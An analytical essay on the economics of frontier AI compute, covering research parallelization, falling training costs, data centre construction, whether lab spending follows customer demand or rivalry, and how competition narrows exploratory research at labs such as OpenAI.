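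Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A company can make twice as many cars by doubling its workers, machines and land, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery.

Economists often represent this by assuming that research speed rises with effort to the power λ, where λ is less than 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 0.5, quadrupling effort doubles the speed, so a project that would have taken a year takes six months and its total cost doubles. If λ is 0.8, doubling the speed takes only about 2.4 times the effort, and the total cost rises by about 20%. How much a lab is willing to pay to finish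 sooner should depend a lot on λ, but nobody has a precise estimate of it for frontier AI.

### Researchers or chips?

Extra chips help less if the lab is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, and *complements* if each needs the other, as taxis and drivers do. If compute and researchers are strong complements, a lab gains little from adding one without the other.

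In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements in AI research, and got opposite results from two models. They were strong substitutes in the first model. The second model accounted for the growing cost of experiments near the scale of the best models, and in it they were strong complements, meaning that one could hardly replace the other.

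In the second model, if a lab gets ten times as much research compute but its best AI system also takes ten times as much compute to train, the lab can run no more full-scale experiments than before. If it can learn only from full-scale experiments, the extra chips don't speed up its research. If small experiments are a good guide to large systems, it can run ten times as many of them, and its researchers' time becomes scarcer than compute.

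Some evidence suggests that small experiments can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Small runs can also understate a change's benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. To match the LSTM's performance, the transformer needed about one sixth of the compute in a tiny run and about one twenty-sixth in a run 30 times larger.

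Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a researcher who knows an idea helps equally at every scale can test it once, with little compute. If the idea's value changes with scale, the researcher has to test it at several sizes to see the trend. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of idea they have, so a cautious lab runs the larger tests more often than turns out to be necessary.

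With AI agents, a lab can now use compute to do part of its researchers' work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8% of their working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

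If agents can write and run experiments but not choose good ones, they will relieve the shortage of programmers but worsen the shortages of chips and good judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about research that AI can only partly automate, and adds that a lack of good data could also hold back progress. In either case, labs would need more compute to run the agents and the additional experiments they propose.

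### Refusing to wait

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance keeps falling as researchers find better methods and better training data. A lab that waits can therefore get the same result for less money.

The rate of decline is very uncertain. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, and he was 80% confident that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his answer might depend on what he had eaten for breakfast. Other estimates also vary widely:

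- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.
- In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.
- Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got sixfold from their main method and higher figures from others.
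- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches the figure in its title by giving more weight to some levels of capability than to others.

The data behind these numbers are thin. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one month gives an implausible result: the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 244 million a year.

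If costs fall by a factor of three each year, a more cautious assumption, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $333 million in a year. Doing it now costs $667 million more, or about $56 million for each month gained. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and adds the extra cost of doing the run now instead of waiting one month.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in a year | Extra cost of going now | Per month gained | Extra cost of not waiting one month |
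|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $500m | $500m | $42m | $56m |
| 3-fold | $333m | $667m | $56m | $87m |
| 10-fold | $100m | $900m | $75m | $175m |
| 50-fold | $20m | $980m | $82m | $278m |

The disagreement among the estimates matters much more for short delays than for a delay of a year. The price of a month ranges from $56 million to $278 million. For a year, the extra cost can't exceed the $1 billion, and a tenfold decline already brings it to $900 million.

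The example leaves out that other people have to bring the cost down. They publish methods, release models whose answers a competitor can use as training data, or show that something is possible. If every lab waited, costs would fall more slowly. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% is consistent with this, but Z.ai's 12.3% isn't, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

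Growth in compute may itself have caused much of the measured decline. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger runs: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If they are right, the savings would have been much smaller had labs kept their runs small. However, they had to extrapolate from tiny experiments across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models. Ho thinks better data also explains a lot of the decline, partly because models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

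A lab that waits also gets only what its rivals had a year earlier. A typical frontier model on the OpenRouter marketplace lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks, so a model that far behind would be worth very little there. The $667 million is therefore best understood as the price of having something new to sell.

### How long should a run last?

Falling costs affect how long a training run lasts as well as when it starts. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* considers a researcher who has to finish a model by a fixed date. The researcher can start early and train for longer, or wait and use better hardware and methods.

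If methods improve threefold a year and a dollar of hardware can do 1.35 times as much each year, the combined improvement is about fourfold a year. A training run that lasts L years starts with technology that is L years old by the deadline, so its useful work is proportional to L divided by 4^L. This is greatest when L is about 0.7 years, and Epoch AI puts the best maximum length at 8.6 months. With Ho's tenfold yearly improvement in methods, the same calculation gives between four and five months.

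The calculation assumes that a lab can't adopt better methods mid-run. But it suggests another reason labs need so many chips. Since 2020 the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 40% a year, which has let labs do larger runs without a matching increase in hardware. Epoch expects runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, a lab that wants a larger run has to use more chips or make better use of those it has.

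### Paying for faster construction

More chips don't help until there is a data centre to run them in. Colossus 1, which Anthropic now rents from SpaceX, is the best-known attempt to build one quickly. xAI built it in a disused factory in Memphis. By its own account, xAI had the first 100,000 Nvidia chips running after 122 days, though others had said the project would take 24 months, and it doubled the number in another 92 days. The grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Local residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution.

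xAI hasn't published what the haste cost, and the 24 months is a comparison chosen by a company that wanted to look fast. But it's easy to see why a lab would pay a lot for temporary power. By Epoch's estimate, a one-gigawatt site costs about $75 million a month to operate. If emergency generators tripled that, they would add $150 million a month. A lab that pays $10 billion a year in rent for a gigawatt evidently values it at more than $800 million a month.

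Idle chips are also expensive because they lose value as newer chips improve. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, $1 billion of chips that wait six months for electricity lose about $140 million in value.

Money can move one company up the queue for turbines, transformers and grid connections, but it can't move every company up at once. If all the labs offer more, they mainly raise the price until manufacturers expand. Larger projects probably also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year between deciding to build a cluster and switching it on. In its example, a cluster that would arrive around 2030 on current trends arrives around 2035.

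The one-year figure is an assumption. Epoch notes that a lab could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its existing compute. The lab would then have less compute for experiments or customers, so it would gain time on one model but might lose time on the next.

### The same work without the money

A university group usually has a fixed allocation of chips and can't rent more to avoid a delay. For example, the larger of the two sets of training runs that Schaipp analysed took another team nearly a million GPU hours, which would cost $1.5 million to $3 million at Denain and Wu's prices. A lab that can spare 10,000 GPUs could finish those runs in about four days, while a group with 100 GPUs would need almost 14 months, even if it used them for nothing else.

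Schaipp, who works at the French public research institute Inria, reused the existing runs instead. He also showed that his formula needs only about 28% as many runs, which would cut the 14 months to about four if the runs were of similar size. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate so far because their own shortage of compute led them to keep their experiments small.

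## Is the spending driven by rivalry or by demand?

Both demand and rivalry drive the spending. Customers want more AI computing than some labs can sell them, and labs want more chips so that they can beat each other to the next model. Without rivals, Anthropic, which has published the most detailed accounts, would spend very roughly a quarter to a half less on compute.

If demand drives the spending, chips should be busy, labs should be turning customers away, and spending should follow revenue. If rivalry drives it, companies should build before the revenue arrives, change their plans when a competitor announces something, and put much of their compute into the next model. A lab with the same customers and no competitors would still buy a lot of chips, so rivalry explains only the spending beyond that level.

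### Are customers waiting for chips?

In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text AI models process, grows about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could serve grows three- to fourfold. They conclude that a compute crunch is near, if it hasn't already begun.

Growth rates alone can't show that a shortage has begun. Suppose customers use 10% of the available capacity. If their use grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.5-fold, they use 29% of capacity after one year, 82% after two, and all of it about ten weeks later. For most of that time, many chips are idle even though use is growing very fast. The estimate is also loose, since a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a frontier model. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that supply and demand are difficult to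 compare directly.

There is better evidence that at least one lab ran short of computing power. Axios reported that paying Anthropic customers ran into usage limits and outages in spring 2026. Usage limits alone are weak evidence, because subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee have no reason to hold back, so even a lab with plenty of chips might impose a cap. But Anthropic tightened its limits at peak hours, which is hard to explain without a shortage.

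OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. So the shortage wasn't universal, and OpenAI could use its spare capacity to attract a rival's customers. Anthropic's shortage was partly a choice. Dario Amodei had signalled he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute, because there was "no hedge on earth" against that mistake.

Price cuts don't explain the growth in demand either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) cites estimates by Mert Demirer and colleagues that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and revenue barely changes. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold in a year. Unless customers respond much more strongly to prices in the long run, most of that increase must have come from people who found more uses for the models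 or switched from a competitor.

The breadth of the demand is less clear. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the annual reports of large American companies for AI adoption. By this measure, 21% of the companies were using AI in production or had integrated it deeply into their business in 2025, up from 5% in 2022. Two thirds of those adopters were technology firms. Demand that depends so heavily on one sector could weaken quickly. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also raises the possibility that the market for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation.

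### Does spending follow revenue?

Anthropic told investors that it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, according to Kahn. That was true in the second quarter of 2026, but not in the quarter before or after.

The half-year totals behind the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The quarterly revenue comes from Williams and the second-quarter compute figure from Gan. The third-quarter compute figure is Josh You's estimate.

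| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2bn | $2.3bn | $0.50 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.10 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.8bn | almost $10bn | about $1.70 |

The order of events in 2026 fits the demand explanation fairly well. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by almost 150% while its compute spending grew by only 64%. In the third, revenue grew by 45% and compute spending by nearly 80%. Anthropic seems to have gained customers faster than it expected and then paid high short-term prices for compute to catch up.

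Revenue can lead to more spending because a lab may need more chips to serve its new customers, or because it may use their money to pay for research it already wanted to do. Anthropic spent $6.6 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% to $2.4 billion, an increase of about $1.4 billion. So at most about a fifth of the additional compute spending went to serving paying customers.

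OpenAI has spent further ahead of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and were never filed with the regulator. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, so it took in about 80 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. The ratio hasn't obviously improved since. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue works out to $40 billion a year, and it planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

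Rivalry would lead companies to spend ahead of revenue, but a company might also do so because it expects demand to grow. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and OpenAI hopes to make money from them later, for example through advertising. Even a monopolist might accept losses for a few years to build an audience that large, though it would have less reason to hurry because its users couldn't switch to a competitor.

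### What do labs use the compute for?

A lab would presumably use most of its compute to serve customers if that were its main problem. Anthropic doesn't, though the most widely quoted figures understate the share that goes to customers.

Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion can't all be compute, because Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion. It is probably the company's total research and development expense, including salaries.

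If the whole $2.4 billion was compute, paying customers accounted for 27% of the total, and about $6.5 billion was left for everything else. Gan gives 27% as an upper limit, presumably because the cost of serving customers can include things other than compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also puts the customers' share at less than a third.

The table compares Anthropic with other labs. The 2025 figures, except OpenAI's, come from Epoch AI, which based its Anthropic figures partly on leaked projections. OpenAI's dollar amounts are approximate because they come from multiplying its reported spending by estimated shares of its compute.

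| Lab and period | Research and development | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.7bn | about 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8bn | $8bn | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.5bn or more (includes free users and internal use) | $2.4bn or less (paying customers only) | at most unclear, see below |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
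| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

The share of Anthropic's 2026 compute spending that went to research is unclear because the $6.5 billion also covers free users and the company's own use of its models. At least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025 by Gan's calculation, and research was only part of that.

At the two biggest labs, demand seems to explain more of OpenAI's growth in compute spending in 2025 than of Anthropic's in 2026. About two thirds of the increase in OpenAI's compute spending between 2024 and 2025 went to serving users, while most of Anthropic's recent increase went to other uses. Part of the contrast comes from the accounting, since OpenAI's figure for serving users includes ChatGPT's free users.

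MiniMax spent about three times its revenue on research compute, and Z.ai spent about seven times its revenue. Demand can't explain this spending because they had too few customers. But any young lab has to build a model before it can sell one, even if it has no rivals.

Customers can account for many of the chips a lab needs even when research uses a large share of its computing. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source who spoke to Axios. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, and its customers need 50,000 of them for the busiest eight hours of the day and 20,000 for the rest. On average, customers use 30,000 chips, or 30% of the total. If the lab gave up research entirely, it would still need 50,000 chips for the busy hours. Some of its research therefore runs on chips it needs for customers anyway.

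Gan finds stronger evidence in the revenue Anthropic gives up. In its filing, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers, and reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. It also calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic sells less compute than customers would buy in order to keep some for research, so it must value the compute it keeps at more than the revenue from selling it. He notes that part of that value is staying ahead of rivals.

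A company that keeps compute for research can give up considerable revenue from customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. An additional dollar of spending would have earned less, because subscribers on a fixed fee pay nothing extra for more use and customers need less compute at night. But even at half the average, Anthropic was giving up more than $3 of immediate revenue for each dollar of compute it kept for research.

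A lab with no rivals might also put research ahead of serving customers if it expected a better model to earn far more later. But it could choose to serve customers first and postpone the research, while Anthropic would risk losing customers to a rival's model by waiting.

### One company that held back and one that changed its mind

Apple has mostly stayed out of the building boom. It reported about $12.7 billion in capital expenditure for its 2025 financial year, roughly what Amazon now spends in two weeks. Yu and colleagues gave their top score for AI adoption from 2023 onwards to every company except Apple in the "Magnificent Seven", the group of the largest American technology firms.

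Apple held back from building even though it had plenty of cash, the same tax rules as its peers and the same reasons to fear missing out, so none of these was enough to make a company build. But Apple had neither a cloud business with customers asking for AI chips nor a frontier lab trying to win a race, so we can't tell from its restraint which of those two mattered more to the others.

A company that doesn't sell AI models itself can wait for several labs to compete and then license a good one. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. For such a company, being late and paying a licence fee is far less harmful than being "out of position", the outcome Zuckerberg feared. But this works only while some lab is willing to license its model, and Apple gives up some control over a technology that its phones may come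 to depend on.

SpaceX's lab, xAI, rushed to build the Colossus data centres for its own models, and Anthropic now rents much of that capacity. The deal for Colossus 1 runs until May 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to CNBC's reading of the SpaceX prospectus, cited in Your AI Reference (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the AI business helped SpaceX make its first profit as a public company.

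xAI built so quickly because of rivalry, and demand for compute made the result profitable. SpaceX chose to rent those chips to a competitor instead of using them for research, whereas Anthropic kept compute for research when it could have sold more to customers. The difference presumably reflects how well each company expected its next model to do.

The demand SpaceX met by renting chips to Anthropic may not have come from the public. Anthropic, a rival of xAI, may be using the chips for research, in which case it rented them for the same reason xAI built the data centre, to compete with other AI companies.

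### Do companies respond to each other's spending?

If rivalry drives investment, a company should build more when a competitor does, even if demand from its own customers hasn't changed. Many episodes fit this pattern. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout around the time Anthropic filed to go public, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's lead in the race could be fleeting as a result. All four big hyperscalers raised their spending plans between January and October 2026.

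Companies that ignored each other would behave in much the same way. They all saw AI revenue surge in the spring, so they could all have raised their spending plans at the same time in response to customer demand.

The smoothness of the spending doesn't show whether rivalry or demand drives it, either. In February 2026, Epoch projected that hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and by its measure they spent $156.1 billion. No company seems to have suddenly changed its spending in reaction to a competitor. But data centres take so long to build that a company's spending in any quarter mostly reflects decisions it made a year or more earlier, so a reaction would show up late and be spread over many months.

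To separate rivalry from demand, researchers could find a case where one company's building changed for reasons unrelated to demand for AI, such as a court blocking a data centre, and see how its competitors responded. If they built less, that would suggest they had been trying to keep up, but if they built more, they were probably hoping to serve the customers the first company could no longer take.

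Even then, there would be few cases to study. Yu and colleagues found no significant relationship between AI adoption and capital expenditure across the S&P 500, because the enormous technology spending came from fewer than half a dozen firms over two years. With so few firms and so short a period, only a large effect could be distinguished from coincidence.

### Scale, capital, tax and governments

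Larger models have generally been better, so a lab would have reason to buy more compute even without competitors. This incentive grows with the business, because a training run costs the same however many people use the resulting model. A model that raised revenue by 5% would be worth $250 million a year to a lab with $5 billion of revenue and $3 billion a year to a lab with $60 billion. A monopolist whose revenue grew from $5 billion to $60 billion would pay up to twelve times as much for the same improvement. This is the best reason not to attribute all spending on research compute to rivalry.

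Lenders' willingness to fund construction explains how companies could build so much, but not why they wanted to. Anthropic held more cash at the end of June 2026 than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Williams. Other companies also borrow to supply it with compute. Epoch AI describes roughly $35 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic and about $15.2 billion of loans to build data centres for those chips. Broadcom, which sells the chips, conditionally backs much of the chip debt in case Anthropic stops paying, and Google conditionally backs the rent that supports the data-centre loans. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

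These guarantees probably make borrowing cheaper than if lenders had to rely on Anthropic alone. The suppliers accept some of the risk in return for sales. If they have underestimated that risk, the industry will have built more than it would have if the price of capital had fully reflected it, whatever its reasons for building.

Tax rules matter less. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it. At a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, this is worth about $3 more for every $100 of servers than spreading the deduction evenly over five years. Hyperscalers' spending was already growing by about 70% a year before the law changed. The rule has a larger effect on cash flow. A company that buys $100 billion of servers saves $21 billion of tax in the first year instead of about $4 billion, provided it has enough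 profit to deduct the cost from.

Competition between governments, mainly the United States and China, affects who can buy chips and how easily companies get permission to build. Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. American executives often cite China when they ask for faster permits or more electricity. But private companies and their lenders pay for nearly all of the American construction and would bear most of the losses, so national rivalry alone doesn't explain why they expect the construction to be profitable.

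The Chinese labs with public accounts also spend far less. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in half a year, under a tenth of Anthropic's rate in 2025, though larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba spend much more than Z.ai. Chinese models still put pressure on American labs. Epoch found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by only about four months. An American lab that wants to charge a high price has to stay ahead of models that customers can download for free. This would be true even if the American and Chinese governments were on excellent terms.

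### Why demand and rivalry are hard to separate

Much of the demand for a lab's services depends on the lab having a better model than its competitors. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. If Anthropic had stopped developing models in the spring, it would have needed fewer chips for research and, before long, fewer for serving customers.

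The figure doesn't show that customers would have left if Anthropic had released nothing new, because some would have kept using the older models. But some probably would have left, if Mowshowitz is right that weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. So a lab that spends compute on research is also trying to keep its customers, and it makes little sense to attribute its inference spending to demand and its research spending to rivalry.

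Using data from the OpenRouter marketplace, Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three quarters of what labs spend on new versions only replaces value lost to competitors. If the same share applied to everything Anthropic spent on compute other than for paying customers, rivalry would account for about $4.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its total compute spending.

That estimate is probably too high. A large company that has built Claude into its systems can't switch as easily as OpenRouter's customers, and some of the compute went to free users and internal work. If only half as much of the spending replaced lost value, the share would be about 27%. But the estimate would be too low if rivals also lead Anthropic to hold more capacity for paying customers than it otherwise would.

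The same difficulty arises one step up the supply chain. When Anthropic rents a data centre from Google, Google records the rent as cloud revenue. Pichai can then cite surging demand for cloud services as a reason to build more. That demand is real, but if Anthropic divides its use of Google's chips among tasks in the same way as the rest of its compute, at least 73 cents of each dollar it pays Google goes to something other than serving paying customers. A truce among the labs would reduce their research budgets, and Google would see customer demand fall as a result.

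## What happens to slow, exploratory research when labs race?

Research at the leading AI labs has probably become narrower and more secretive as competition has grown, but the labs don't seem to be doing less of it. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $8–9 billion in 2025. Researchers who have left the labs complain mostly about which ideas get chips and how hard it has become to publish.

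People often confuse the complaint that labs do less research with the complaints that they study fewer ideas or publish less. A lab that doubles its research budget and spends it all on one kind of model is doing more research on fewer ideas. A lab that stops publishing may still be studying what it studied before. In either case, outsiders see fewer surprising papers, as they would if the lab had cut its research.

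### The academic pace

At its best, a university lets researchers choose their own questions, spend years on one project, fail without losing their jobs and publish whatever they find. It also gives them very little money. (Many academics would laugh at this description, since a professor who lives on short grants has to pick questions that a funder likes, and a doctoral student can't afford to fail for long.)

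Some evidence suggests that patient funding leads to more influential research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compared two groups of accomplished American biologists. One group had money from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds a person for five years at a time and tolerates early failures. The other relied on government grants, which are shorter and fund a specific project. The Hughes scientists wrote almost twice as many papers that ranked among the most cited 1%, but also more papers that flopped. Some of the difference may come from how the institute chooses scientists, since it picks people it expects to do well.

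Academics race too, since whoever publishes a result first gets most of the credit. In interviews for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), astronomers linked this pressure to premature papers, results split into small pieces across several papers, and a reluctance to share information. They also valued competition when rival groups checked each other's results.

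### What a race does to protein research

The best measurements of such a race come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models two scientists who may be working on the same protein. Each can publish now, or spend longer improving the work and risk the other publishing first. Proteins likely to bring many citations attract more scientists, so the model predicts that scientists will rush their work on the most important proteins and do that work worst.

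Structural biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into a quality index. They measured speed as the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure. They counted a protein as contested if a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team released theirs, since both teams must have been working on it at the same time. This happened for about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories.

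They also needed to measure importance in a way that didn't depend on how well the work turned out. They predicted each structure's citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The predictions are rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in actual citation ranks. The final sample has 20,434 newly solved structures.

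Proteins near the top of the predicted ranking (the 90th percentile) were over 60% more likely to be contested than those near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists solved their structures faster, but the results were of lower quality. Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded consortia set up to solve a wide range of structures. The consortia care much less about being first, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for everyone else. The pattern is weaker among the consortia, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain all of it.

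| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months (11%) faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same difference, after subtracting the consortia's pattern | over 4 months (20%) faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins, ordinary laboratories | about 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

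A drop of 0.4 standard deviations would move a typical structure from the middle of the ranking to about the 34th percentile. The last row is a separate check using human proteins. Scientists are 3.3 percentage points more likely to race for these because they matter more for medicine, but human proteins are no more complex than others by the available measures.

The consortia were also faster overall, taking 0.6 years per structure compared with 1.7, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. Their proteins were somewhat simpler too. So the scientists who cared least about winning did better work on the most promising proteins and released it sooner.

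Hill and Stein then asked researchers in a survey to imagine a project. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that they were probably alone expected to take 17. The people with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Answers from 8,237 researchers across the sciences mostly followed the same pattern, though fewer than one in ten of those invited had replied.

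Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed work, at about $120,000 per structure.

The penalty for losing these races is fairly mild. A companion study, Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), found that losing papers received about a fifth fewer citations. Competition for credit can therefore make scientists hurry even when winners and losers share it fairly evenly. Sharing credit more equally would give scientists more time, but Hill and Stein warned in a 2020 version of their paper that it might also discourage scientists from starting important projects.

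Much of the work at an AI lab, such as testing a model or cleaning its training data, resembles solving protein structures because it goes better with more time, and a rival's release leaves less time for it. But Hill and Stein studied how well people carry out projects whose value everyone can see. They say their predictions may not apply to the search for new lines of inquiry, where researchers disagree about what is promising, or to work whose quality depends on lucky breakthroughs. The usual worry about AI labs is that they don't start this kind of exploratory research at all.

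### Why rivals might choose the same idea

Competition can narrow research even if every lab works carefully. In a simple example, two labs want to solve the same problem, which is worth 100 to whoever solves it. A familiar approach has a 50% chance of working and an unusual one has a 30% chance. Each lab can try only one, and if both succeed they split the prize.

If both labs try the familiar approach, they succeed or fail together and each expects to earn 25. A lab that switched to the unusual approach would have a 15% chance of winning the whole prize and a 15% chance of sharing it, so it would expect to earn only 22.5. So neither switches, and there is a 50% chance that somebody solves the problem. A single owner would put one lab on each approach and raise the chance to 65%.

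Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that competing firms tend to choose research projects that are too similar. But Luís Cabral found in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) that a firm that is behind has more reason to try a risky idea, while the leader prefers to play safe. A race could therefore encourage exploration at some labs and discourage it at others.

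### The dispute at OpenAI

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The report, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, drew on ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits to start a project. Several people said executives had often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or had granted them too little compute to test whether an idea worked. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

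A former senior employee said OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person said the "crazy, cut-throat race" to have the best model every quarter pushes companies towards what they already know how to do. A third thought OpenAI couldn't risk slowing down while Google and Anthropic had stronger models.

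The report linked three departures to the change of strategy, but two of them had little to do with compute. Andrea Vallone, who worked on how models should behave, left for Anthropic after OpenAI asked her to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, a mission two people called "impossible". The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI's economic research was turning into promotion for the company.

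Jerry Tworek's departure in January fits the complaint better. He had spent nearly seven years at OpenAI and led its work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He told his team that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. One such topic was continual learning, in which models keep learning from new data without forgetting what they knew. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the argument ended in a stand-off with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

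However, people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising. A chief scientist at a lab with no competitors would also turn down projects he expected to fail.

Tworek later said that all the major labs were refining the same technology and selling products that barely differed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He blamed the competition to have the best model and the need to justify the cost of chips. He also blamed rigid team structures, which can develop in any large company, and salaries so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs on research that is likely to fail. The salaries are probably another result of the race, since labs bid against each other for the same few people.

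Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this view. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and includes hundreds of projects that researchers proposed themselves. He added that releasing products improves the science by bringing faster feedback.

Two months earlier, Chen had described how OpenAI divides its research compute on the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every month or two, he and Pachocki review and rank about 300 projects. He said the hardest part is deciding that OpenAI can't fund a project for now. He claimed that exploration uses more compute than training the models OpenAI releases, and warned against chasing small updates that would put the company ahead for a few weeks. The podcast came out on 1 December 2025, the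 day Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

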